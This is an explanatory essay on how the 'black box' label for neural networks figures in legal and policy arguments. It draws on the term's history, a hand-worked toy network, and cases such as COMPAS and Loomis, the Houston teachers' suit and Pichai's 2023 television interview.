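# How the "black box" description of neural networks has been used in policy and liability arguments

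## What "black box" means in arguments about AI

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are known but whose inner workings are not. Engineers coined the term, and since the 2010s judges, regulators, journalists, companies and campaigners have applied it to machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from examples. They apply it above all to neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and many automated decisions. They have drawn different legal and political conclusions from it. Some conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed when such a system does harm. Others conclude that the maker must pay, or that governments should ban the use of such systems altogether. Still others answer that researchers have worked out how these systems operate, or soon will, and that no new rule is necessary.

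These conclusions cannot all hold for the same system under the same law. They conflict partly because people use "black box" to make several different claims, and partly because of the legal rules they attach to the phrase.

### A neural network worked by hand

The word "neural" suggests a closer link to biology than these networks have. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2020) explains that the name comes from a simplified model of the human neuron from 1943, and that the networks now used to process language no longer draw on that inspiration. They run on arithmetic, and a small enough network can be calculated by hand.

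Take an invented lender whose network has two inputs: how many other loans an applicant has, and how many times the applicant changed jobs in the past year. Between the inputs and the final score sit two "hidden units", A and B. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. A hidden unit then turns any negative total into zero. Here is the whole network:

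- A = loans + job changes
- B = loans + job changes − 1
- score = A − 2B − 0.5

The network scores four applicants, and the lender declines anyone whose score is above zero. Nine numbers determine the network's output: four weights from the inputs to the hidden units (all 1), the hidden units' constants (0 and −1), two weights from the hidden units to the score (1 and −2), and a final constant (−0.5).

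| Other loans | Job changes | A | B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | approve |

Anyone can check the sums by hand. Suppose the second applicant asks why the lender said no. A plausible answer is "because you have another loan", since the lender would have said yes without it. But the fourth applicant, who was approved, also has another loan and would have been declined without it. Whether a loan counts for or against an applicant depends on the other input, so none of the nine numbers determines it alone.

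A plain points system could not behave like this. Suppose it gives *p* points for a loan, *q* for a job change and a constant *c*, and declines anyone whose total is above zero. It declines the second and third applicants only if *p* + *c* > 0 and *q* + *c* > 0, and approves the first only if *c* ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives *p* + *q* + 2*c* > 0, so *p* + *q* + *c* is greater than −*c*, which is at least zero. The system must therefore decline the fourth applicant. Hidden units remove this restriction, which is also why an input to a network with hidden units need not have one fixed effect.

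With only four rows to look at, a patient reader can still find a rule: the network declines people who have exactly one of the two marks against them. But the table does not show how the network gets there, and a different network produces the same four scores:

- A = loans − job changes
- B = job changes − loans
- score = A + B − 0.5

Someone who tested both networks on the four applicants would call them identical. But for a fifth applicant, with two other loans and no job change, the first network gives −0.5 and approves, while the second gives 1.5 and declines. Even when two systems agree on every test case, the results don't establish what either will do with a case outside the test.

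In practice, a training procedure sets the weights, and nobody writes down a rule about loans. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described essentially the procedure developers still use: run the network on an example, measure the gap between the actual output and the desired one, adjust the weights to shrink the gap, and repeat. Suppose the lender's records show that a borrower with two other loans and no job change failed to repay, so that the desired score is 0.5 where the first network gives −0.5. Changing B's weight in the score from −2 to −1 closes the gap, but it also changes the fourth applicant's result from approve to decline, because that applicant produces the same values of A and B. To get both cases right, training has to alter the earlier weights too. Real training adjusts all the weights slightly, many times, across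 a very large number of examples.

This network has nine numbers, while large language models have billions of weights and too many possible inputs to list in a table. Their operations are still simple. Alan Turing wrote in 1948, in a line that Jurafsky and Martin quote at the head of their chapter, that machines of this type can behave "in a very complicated manner" when they have many units.

### From the bomb-sight to the laboratory

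Wordorigins.org's *black box* (2020), a history of the phrase, traces it to the dark metal housings of early electronics. A 1932 magazine article described an operator on a destroyer steering the crewless battleship USS *Utah* from a "little black box" with typewriter-like keys. A 1943 newspaper used the phrase for the device that aimed the guns of a B-17 bomber. By 1949 the phrase no longer referred to colour, and two writers in the *Bell System Technical Journal* proposed treating the transistor, then a new invention, as a black box. An engineer could measure the electrical behaviour at its terminals and design a circuit around it without knowing the physics inside.

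The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a theory of the black box in a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In Ashby's problem, an engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and must work out what he can about its contents. The engineer records what he does to the box at each moment and what the box does next, then looks for regularities in this record, which Ashby called a protocol.

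On the first page of the chapter, Ashby gave two practical examples of the problem. In one, a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong, and somebody had to decide whether to repair or scrap it without opening it. In the other, telephone engineers had to find faults in a mass of working machinery that they could not take apart without good reason. The bomb-sight was closed deliberately, while the telephone exchange was hard to inspect because there was too much of it. The modern debate has the same ambiguity about why a system is a black box.

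Lawyers who borrow the phrase tend to leave out two more of Ashby's points. The first is that everything is a black box to some degree. A bicycle seems open to view, but nobody sees the forces between atoms that hold the metal together, and a child can learn to ride without knowing about them. On this account, whether something is a black box depends on the observer as well as the object. The second is that an observer can still have useful knowledge of a black box. An experimenter who has fully worked out how each of several boxes responds to its inputs, and knows how they are connected, can predict what the whole assembly will do. For systems too large for any observer to take in all the information, Ashby advised settling for partial knowledge that is enough for the practical purpose.

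In *Science in Action*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1987) took the phrase "black box" from the cyberneticians and applied it to facts and machines that people have stopped arguing about. His example is a programmer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in 1985 who displays the DNA double helix on an Eclipse computer and treats both as settled. In Cambridge in 1951, rival researchers were still fighting over the shape of DNA, and in Massachusetts in 1980, engineers could not keep the computer running for more than a few seconds. Scholars of technology now call this change "blackboxing". In Latour's sense, something becomes a black box because it works and people lose interest in its history, and anyone willing to go back to the controversy can reopen it. His usage is a useful reminder that a finished product conceals choices that somebody made, but it does not imply that those choices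 were unknowable.

"Black box" can also mean a flight recorder, which is nearly the opposite sense, because crash investigators use the recorder to find out what happened. The device is orange, to make it easier to find, and gets its name from the old custom of calling any boxed electronic device a black box. The New York *Daily News* was using the phrase in this sense by January 1961, when data from a recorder helped to explain a collision over Staten Island that had killed 134 people. Policy writing still mixes the two senses. People who propose putting a black box in every car want a record of events, while people who complain that a car is a black box mean that nobody can tell why it did what it did. Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), which did much to spread the phrase among lawyers, uses both meanings.

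### Secrecy, complexity, unpredictability

In legal arguments, "black box" usually stands for one of three claims about an AI system. Secrecy means that someone knows how the system works, or could find out, and withholds that information. Complexity means that nobody can explain in usable terms why the system gave a particular output, even if they can read every number in it. Unpredictability means that nobody can reliably say in advance what the system will do in a new situation.

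*How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known attempt to sort out the first two. Burrell distinguished three sources of what she called opacity. The first is deliberate concealment by companies or states, and the second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read computer code. The third is machine learning itself, because a procedure that handles thousands of quantities at once does not match the way people reason. Burrell illustrated this with a network that recognises handwritten digits and a spam filter. The classification is useful because each source needs a different remedy. A disclosure order deals with concealment, and an expert witness or better education deals with illiteracy, but neither does much about the third source, which puzzles experts too.

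Of the forms of opacity on Burrell's list, technical illiteracy matters least for legal purposes, because courts regularly hear experts on unfamiliar subjects. Unpredictability is not on the list and belongs in a separate category, since it concerns what a system will do next, whereas opacity concerns how well people understand what it has already done.

Each property can occur alone. For example, a lender's scoring system could be secret without being hard to explain or predict. If the lender scores applicants with six written rules and keeps them confidential, applicants cannot see the rules, but any employee with access to them can explain every decision and predict the next one.

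A network can be called a black box because of its complexity alone, even if all its weights are published. Suppose a network with thousands of weights takes an applicant's answers to twenty yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or a no. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, and a computer can run them all in a short time and store the results in a table. The operator could then look up the decision for any applicant, but would still have no reason to give a person who was turned down.

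Ashby's example of a roulette wheel shows that a system can be unpredictable without being complicated or hidden, though he used it to make a different point. Ashby wrote that the colour of the next throw is "almost certainly not predictable", while the probability of red stays at about a half. A casino can therefore forecast its yearly takings rather well even though it cannot forecast a single spin. Whether a system is predictable depends on what one is trying to predict. Legal questions often concern a system's overall pattern of results, even when a defendant would prefer to discuss whether a single result could have been predicted.

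The properties do tend to occur together. A company has more to hide when its product is intricate, and people who do not understand how a system works will have trouble predicting what it will do outside the cases they have tested, as the lender's fifth applicant showed. But because this is only a tendency, someone who has established one of the three claims still needs evidence for the others.

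### The legal ideas

Six legal ideas recur in these disputes and are easiest to see in a single accident. Suppose a neural network controls the dosing of a hospital's pump, and the pump gives a patient far too much of a drug.

If the patient sues the maker for negligence (carelessness), the court will ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the maker's position would have expected that kind of harm. A maker of drug pumps should anticipate overdoses, and courts generally do not require that anyone could have predicted the hour or the exact dose.

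The patient must also show causation, the link between the maker's conduct or product and the injury. Perhaps the network chose the wrong dose, a nurse typed in the wrong body weight, or the patient would have collapsed anyway.

The burden of proof is a party's duty to prove a fact, and that party loses on the point if the evidence is inconclusive. In an injury lawsuit, the injured person normally bears this burden. Legislatures and courts sometimes lighten it with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it.

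Under strict liability, the maker is responsible without any proof of carelessness, but in product cases the injured person usually still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. One kind of defect is a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's plan rather than in a single unit. Lawyers often prove a design defect by pointing to a safer design that would have worked, such as a pump with a fixed upper limit that the network cannot override.

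The sixth idea, the duty to give reasons, concerns decisions more than accidents. Some laws require a lender, an employer or a public authority to tell people why it decided against them. Sufficient reasons can range from a short list of main factors to an account detailed enough for the person to challenge.

### How the arguments work

Calo (2016) argues in *Robots as Legal Metaphors* that every metaphor is in its own way an argument, and that the comparison a court picks for a new technology can decide the case. For example, the US Constitution protects an email more strongly against searches if a court likens it to a sealed letter than if it likens it to a postcard. Calo also cites an experiment in which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of crime in an imaginary city. When the description called crime a virus, 56 percent of the recommendations were for more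 law enforcement, compared with 74 percent when it called crime a wild beast.

The change of metaphor had a large effect, but enforcement was the more popular answer under both descriptions, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* points out. The Institute's survey collects 55 comparisons for AI and lists "black box" among those that describe what AI *is*. On Ashby's account, that classification is wrong because the phrase describes an observer's position in relation to the system. This matters in court because a patient may be unable to see how a system works even though the engineers who built it can. Legal scholars also use the phrase in different ways. In the writing that *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) reviewed, "black box" sometimes means that a system is a trade secret, sometimes that it is inscrutable, and sometimes both.

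Whatever the metaphor adds, a legal conclusion needs more than a description. The arguments share a form:

1. The system has a certain property (nobody can explain its outputs, say).
2. A legal rule attaches a consequence to that property.
3. Therefore the consequence follows.

People who say "it's a black box, so..." usually leave out the legal rule that connects the missing explanation to their conclusion, and they disagree about that rule. Suppose nobody, including the maker, can say why the pump's network chose that dose. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the patient has to identify something the maker did carelessly, and loses if the missing explanation was the only way to prove it. If a legislature adds a presumption that the product was defective whenever technical complexity makes proof excessively hard, the missing explanation helps the patient, and the maker has to disprove the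 defect or pay. If the law says that no machine may set a dose unless a doctor can review its reasons, the hospital must switch the pump off, even if it has never hurt anyone. A regulator that approves devices on their results in clinical trials may consider the missing explanation irrelevant and approve the pump. Anyone who defends one of these outcomes has to defend the rule behind it, because the network is equally unexplained in every case.

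Other arguments fail because they prove one property and then rely on another. Suppose the maker's trials recorded ten serious overdoses in 100,000 doses, and its engineers cannot explain any of them. The maker says that its network is a black box and that it therefore could not have foreseen the patient's injury. The network is a black box in the sense of complexity, but the conclusion requires unpredictability, specifically that overdoses as a kind of harm were beyond reasonable expectation. The maker's own trial data show otherwise. The patient's lawyers can make the same mistake in reverse. If the maker has refused to hand over its test logs, that shows secrecy, but not that the pump is beyond anyone's understanding, and the sensible first request is for an order to produce the logs.

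## How journalists and executives made the phrase familiar

The best-known complaints about black boxes in 2015 and 2016 were about companies that would not say how their systems worked. In April 2023, Google's chief executive used the phrase on television about a chatbot whose answers Google's own staff could not fully explain. As the phrase came to refer to complexity rather than secrecy, ordering a company to disclose how its system worked would address less of the complaint.

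### Secret scores

In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale (2015) mainly criticized secrecy at credit bureaus, search engines and banks. He described three ways in which firms keep a black box closed: they put up real barriers, such as passwords; they bind employees to legal duties of confidentiality; and when someone does gain access, they may obfuscate, for instance by answering a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale called the result opacity, which he defined as "remediable incomprehensibility", meaning that it could be fixed.

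Pasquale thought that complexity mattered less than secrecy in technology companies. Google's search engineers worked on their own company's copies of the web, and outsiders found their methods hard to understand mostly because of secrecy and scale. He was more worried about complexity in finance, where firms had responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated. He wanted regulators to limit the added complexity if it brought no substantial gain in efficiency.

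The book opens with an early version of the argument that a black box needs no rules. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, had claimed that nobody, including regulators, could get more than a glimpse of how even the simplest modern financial system works. Pasquale accepted that if this were true, a libertarian policy would seem the only reasonable one. He replied that financiers might be keeping their dealings opaque to escape regulation. He probably conceded too much, because a regulator can make banks hold more capital without understanding every trade.

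Pasquale also suspected that managers hid behind their models. In *Frank Pasquale unravels the new machine age of algorithms and bots*, an interview with Selinger, he described a lawsuit that accused a ratings agency of exaggerating the creditworthiness of mortgage-backed securities. Part of the case concerned whether the agency should have added 600,000 mortgages to a sample of 150,000 that suited its main clients. With the larger sample, the loans central to the housing crisis looked riskier. If the accusation was right, the problem was a person's choice of data, which a court could examine without having to understand how the model worked.

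A year later, Julia Angwin and three other journalists published ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, none of them about race. The reporters obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of those people faced new charges within two years.

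Of the people whom COMPAS rated likely to re-offend, 61 percent were arrested again. Only 20 percent of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so. The reporters also found that the errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not re-offend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did re-offend, it had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0 percent of Black defendants. With criminal history, later offending, age and gender held constant, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a higher-risk score for crime of any kind.

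Northpointe rejected the analysis and published a report of its own. Its defence was that a given score meant about the same chance of re-offending whatever the defendant's race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, writing in The Washington Post (2016), traced the quarrel to a disagreement about what fairness means. Both sides could have their sums right, as an invented tool shows. In each of two groups of 100 people, 60 percent of those it labels high risk re-offend, and so do 30 percent of those it labels low risk:

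| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 30 |
| High risk and re-offended | 36 | 18 |
| High risk and did not re-offend | 24 | 12 |
| Labelled low risk | 40 | 70 |
| Low risk and re-offended | 12 | 21 |
| Low risk and did not re-offend | 28 | 49 |

The label means the same in both groups, so the tool passes Northpointe's test. It fails ProPublica's test because 24 of the 52 people in Group A who did not re-offend were labeled high risk (46 percent), compared with 12 of 61 in Group B (20 percent). The gap arises because more people re-offend in Group A than in Group B, 48 compared with 39, and the tool labels more people in Group A high risk. Seeing inside the tool would not settle which test a court should care about.

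Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula just before publication but withheld the exact calculations as proprietary, so neither defendants nor the public could see what was driving the disparity. The reporters could still find the disparity because they needed only the scores and the later criminal records. The formula alone would not have revealed the error rates, because it contains no record of who re-offended. Downey has since replicated the analysis in *Predicting Crime*. ProPublica did not show that COMPAS was too complex for anyone to explain, and nothing in its reporting suggests that Northpointe's staff failed to understand their own scores.

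In one of ProPublica's cases, the people involved could even say what the score had done. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the lawyers on both sides had agreed on a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw Zilly's high-risk score, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, a co-founder of Northpointe, testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS. (The Wisconsin Supreme Court went on to allow such scores at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*.)

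### "No one really knows"

Computer scientists worried about programs that nobody understood long before neural networks became popular. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, which Eurozine quotes at length, has a chapter on "incomprehensible programs." Weizenbaum wrote that teams of programmers built large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. Knowledge of how such systems work is lost over time, whereas no programmer has that knowledge of a trained network to begin with.

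That newer claim reached a general audience in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017), an *MIT Technology Review* article by Will Knight, the magazine's senior editor for AI. According to the line under the headline, "no one really knows" how the most advanced algorithms do what they do. Knight was more careful in the article itself, where he described an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia that had learned to drive by watching a human. He wrote that its engineers "may struggle to isolate the reason for any single action".

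Knight himself noted the change in meaning. Mathematical models were already helping to decide who got parole, a loan or a job, and he thought anyone with access to those models could understand how they reached their results. The obstacle there was access, which is the problem Pasquale described. Knight argued that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, could make such decisions inscrutable even with access, which is a claim about complexity. He also made a claim about unpredictability, that it would be hard to predict when these techniques would fail unless researchers made them more understandable.

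The last step is weaker than the others, as one of Knight's own examples shows. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, built a system called Deep Patient that predicted disease from patients' records. Joel Dudley, who led the team, said it was "just way better" than other methods, and that he did not know how it anticipated schizophrenia. The team could therefore measure how well the system performed without being able to explain how it worked. However, the team had no rationale to give a doctor deciding whether to change a patient's drugs, and no warning of when the good results might stop.

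What "no one knows" about a network can sometimes be discovered later. *Can we open the black box of AI?*, an article in Scientific American, describes how the researcher Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a vehicle in the early 1990s and saw it fail at a bridge. After testing its responses to many different images, he found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass. He discovered this by Ashby's method of varying the inputs and looking for regularities in the outputs, having learned very little from the network's weights.

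### Pichai on *60 Minutes*

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, appeared on the American programme *60 Minutes* on April 16, 2023, shortly after Google released its chatbot Bard and less than a month after an open letter called for a pause in AI development. CBS News published the full exchange in its transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* The presenter, Scott Pelley, had just told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected. Pichai replied that everyone in the field calls an aspect of this a black box, and that "you can't quite tell why it said this" or why it got something wrong. He added that researchers had some ideas and that their understanding was improving.

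Pichai was describing complexity, while Pelley's introduction was about unpredictability. Earlier in the broadcast, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, had explained that Bard predicts the most probable next words from patterns in the text it has learned from. Google's staff understood this procedure but could not explain particular answers.

Pelley's example added to the confusion. He said that a Google program had adapted to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Manyika made the narrower claim that the program could translate Bengali after very little prompting in it. Google could have checked its records to find out whether the training data included Bengali, without understanding how the network worked.

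The headline on Fox News' *Google CEO admits people ‘don’t fully understand’ how artificial intelligence works* omitted the qualifications and presented a remark about unexplained answers as an admission about the whole technology, although the article mentioned that experts had "some ideas". AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) said that viewers of the programme might think AI models were now learning and thinking on their own.

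Pelley then asked why Google had turned the system loose on society if it did not fully understand it. Pichai answered that he didn't think we fully understand how a human mind works either. (When a reader posted Knight's article on an engineering forum in 2017, the first reply was "Nobody knows how Einstein thinks, either.") The comparison is fair as a point about explanation, but it is a weaker answer to Pelley than it seems, because employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work even though they cannot read their employees' minds.

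### Mystery as advertisement and excuse

Campolo and Crawford (2020) criticize this way of talking in *Enchanted Determinism*. They argue that researchers, companies and journalists present deep learning as magical and beyond current scientific understanding, yet accurate enough to reveal who people really are. In their account, the mystery makes the system impressive and also places it beyond responsibility and liability, since its makers can ask "how could we have known?"

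One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tried to infer sexual orientation from photographs on a US dating site. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simpler statistical model used the scores to classify the person. The model was right 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women, while human judges recruited online were right 61 and 54 percent of the time. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the study offered an accuracy figure in place of an explanation. The researchers also used only white faces and allowed only two sexual orientations, and anyone could see and challenge those choices without examining how the network worked.

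Williams also argues, in *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024), that hype lets AI's proponents claim that they have built something very powerful but have no responsibility for it or control over it. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) describes claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility.

An executive accused of this can fairly reply that the statements were true. Campolo and Crawford quote a 2017 research paper that described understanding of how and why neural networks succeed as "still lacking", and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, who called deep learning "still a kind of magic". They accept that the talk of magic is more than marketing, since experts with nothing to sell use it too. They object to its effect, but their evidence for that effect is thinner, and they name no company that escaped liability by claiming its system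 was a mystery.

People have also used the phrase to argue for caution. Knight wanted deep learning kept out of important decisions until its creators understood it better. The roboticist Alan Winfield told Scientific American in 2017 that after a serious driverless-car accident it would be "simply not acceptable" to tell a judge that nobody understood why the car did what it did. Pichai called for regulation, laws against abuse and international treaties, and said that Google was holding back more advanced versions of Bard for testing. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, saw the interview as part of a publicity campaign by a worried company. The interview could have been both a call for caution and part of such a campaign, because admitting flaws can be good publicity.

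Pichai's most useful statement for liability that evening was about fabricated answers, not black boxes. Bard had recommended five books on inflation, none of which existed, and Pelley asked whether Google was seeing many such fabrications. Pichai said yes, "which is expected". Google knew that Bard would invent some titles, even though it could not explain why Bard invented a particular one. An executive who has said this on television cannot easily claim that the fabrications were unforeseeable, and claimants have since cited companies' own warnings against them.

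### Whether the phrase changes minds

There is little evidence that the words affect what the public wants from the law, though critics and defenders both assume they do. The experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus did test the effect of metaphor, but it was not about AI.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained from a focus on the injuries those weapons cause, while the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots". A vivid description that works for one technology may therefore do little for another. The Institute also notes that a vague term, such as "ethical AI", can help people with different aims support the same policy. "Black box" may work in the same way, since a campaigner who wants a formula published and one who wants neural networks kept out of courtrooms can both sign a statement against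 black boxes. This is a guess about coalitions and doesn't show how many readers changed their minds.

Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They could give people the same account of an accident, tell some that the company refuses to release its logs and others that its engineers cannot explain what happened, and then ask both groups who should pay. The claim that the phrase's meaning shifted from secrecy to complexity also needs better evidence than a few prominent works, which overlap in time. *Can we open the black box of AI?* and *Machine Bias* both appeared in 2016. A yearly count of how often newspapers used the phrase in each sense would show whether the older meaning faded or continued alongside the newer one.

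## Trade secrecy in sentencing, employment and housing cases

Some systems are black boxes only because their owners keep them confidential. In lawsuits over these systems, the information exists, and the parties are disputing who has to do without it. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential. In American cases involving trade secrets and prison sentences or teachers' jobs, one court accepted a score, another condemned the use of one and a third ordered disclosure. A housing agency once proposed a rule under which a vendor's trade secret would have protected the vendor's customers.

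### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-known decision is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence". The prosecutor still relied on the scores, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

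Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and earlier courts had held that this includes a chance to check the report given to the judge. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that rested partly on material the defence had never seen. Loomis said COMPAS put him in the same position, because Northpointe would not disclose how it weighed the factors in his score.

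The court disagreed because Loomis could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that came with them. It added that the trial judge had seen only what Loomis had seen. Selbst and colleagues, following the law professor Rebecca Wexler, rightly find this last reason amazing. If the judge and the defendant are equally ignorant, neither has an unfair advantage, but Loomis was claiming a right to be sentenced on accurate information.

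Checking the answers has limited value without the weights. Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record whom the parole board turned down after COMPAS rated him high risk. Rodríguez found that an official had answered one of the questions wrongly, but he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score because the formula was secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court did limit what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to lock someone up or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Any report containing the scores must also carry four warnings about their accuracy:

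- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

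Selbst and colleagues call the resulting rule "notably hollow". A judge who reads the warnings learns that there is a problem but not how far to discount the score. The second warning, that no Wisconsin validation study had been done, is the most telling, because the state could have validated COMPAS without seeing the formula, as New York and California had done. New York found the accuracy satisfactory. California's reviewers found no sound evidence in 2007 that the tool predicted re-offending there. A 2010 study then reported that it was reliable, though the tool's violence scale fell short of the usual standard. The Wisconsin court could have required such a study before judges used the scores, but it required only a notice that there wasn't one.

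Loomis was a weak test case in one respect, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views, then declined in June 2017 to hear the appeal. The vendor, equivant, had already announced the state ruling under the headline "Wisconsin vs. Loomis" and the subtitle "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

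### What Northpointe was protecting

COMPAS was a black box because of secrecy. It was not a neural network, and its formula was not hard to follow. Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, which the court cited, published the form of the score for violent re-offending and left out the weights:

score = −*w*₁(age) − *w*₂(age at first arrest) + *w*₃(history of violence) + *w*₄(problems with work and education) + *w*₅(history of noncompliance)

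COMPAS uses a points system with no hidden units. If a clerk overstates a prisoner's history of noncompliance by one point, the score rises by *w*₅, and anyone who knows that weight can correct the score by hand. To correct the rating, a defendant would also need the table that converts the raw score into a rating from one to ten, which depends on the group Northpointe used for comparison. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, complained that the judge did not know whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for models simple enough to follow from input to output, also treats COMPAS as a proprietary black box.

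In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared the accuracy of COMPAS with that of 400 people recruited online. They took 1,000 defendants from the Broward County records that ProPublica had published and wrote a short description of each, giving age, sex, current charge and criminal history but not race. Each participant read 50 descriptions and guessed who would be arrested again within two years. Participants were right 62.1 percent of the time on average. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67.0 percent of the time. COMPAS was correct for 65.2 percent of the same defendants.

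They then fitted a simple statistical model with only two inputs, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 66.8 percent of the time across the wider set of records, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS. Predicting that nobody would re-offend would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

The finding about lay people is the weaker of the two, because the participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, and judges get no such feedback. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 without feedback, people did worse. But the two-input model alone raises the question of why a state should buy a secret formula when it could publish one that works about as well. Northpointe's successor, equivant, replied that the risk scale used only six inputs, not all 137 answers in the questionnaire, which makes the formula look even easier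 to explain.

However, publication would not have removed the racial gap. The lay judges, who did not know the defendants' race, wrongly predicted re-offending for 37 percent of the Black defendants who did not re-offend and 27 percent of the white defendants who did not. COMPAS showed a somewhat wider gap on the same defendants.

### Houston's teachers

A year after *Loomis*, a federal court in Texas was much less accepting of similar secrecy in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district had bought EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and used the scores to decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS kept its equations and source code confidential. The teachers' union argued that its members could lose their jobs over scores they had no means of checking.

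The judge, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss that claim. Drawing on the union's expert, he wrote that without the company's information the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores. It also would not promptly fix errors, because correcting one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The union's best argument was that nobody could check the scores, which did not require proving them wrong. Smith rejected its separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all.

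Smith did not order SAS to disclose anything. He reasoned that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that fall short of due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled in October 2017, before a final judgment, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

This answer appeals to vendors because they keep their secrets and lose only a customer. It would also have worked in Wisconsin, where the trial judge said the score had not affected the sentence. Courts can distinguish the two cases by how much weight officials gave the score, which was one factor among several for Loomis and often the main one in Houston. But that distinction gives decision-makers a reason to say afterwards that the score made no difference, which a defendant can hardly ever disprove.

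### Source code in criminal trials

Disputes in criminal trials are usually about access to the software behind the prosecution's evidence, and for years defendants mostly lost them. Selbst and colleagues cite three examples: a Florida court found in 2008 that the source code of a breath-testing machine was not "material" enough to disclose, an Arizona court found in 2009 that defendants had not shown a "substantial need" for such code, and a California court ruled in 2015 that the code of a DNA program had not been shown to be "relevant and necessary". These tests are hard to meet because the best proof that a program contains a relevant error is usually in the program itself.

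Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) argues that courts should not recognize a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. Such a privilege would let vendors withhold even relevant evidence, and Wexler argues that they don't need that much protection. Judges can already refuse requests for irrelevant material, and when they order disclosure, they can issue a protective order limiting who may see the material and how it may be used. Civil courts use these orders in disputes between businesses that may be direct competitors, whereas a criminal defendant is not competing with the vendor. Wexler also warns that a privilege would invite companies to claim too much, because the defence cannot easily contest a claim about documents it has never read.

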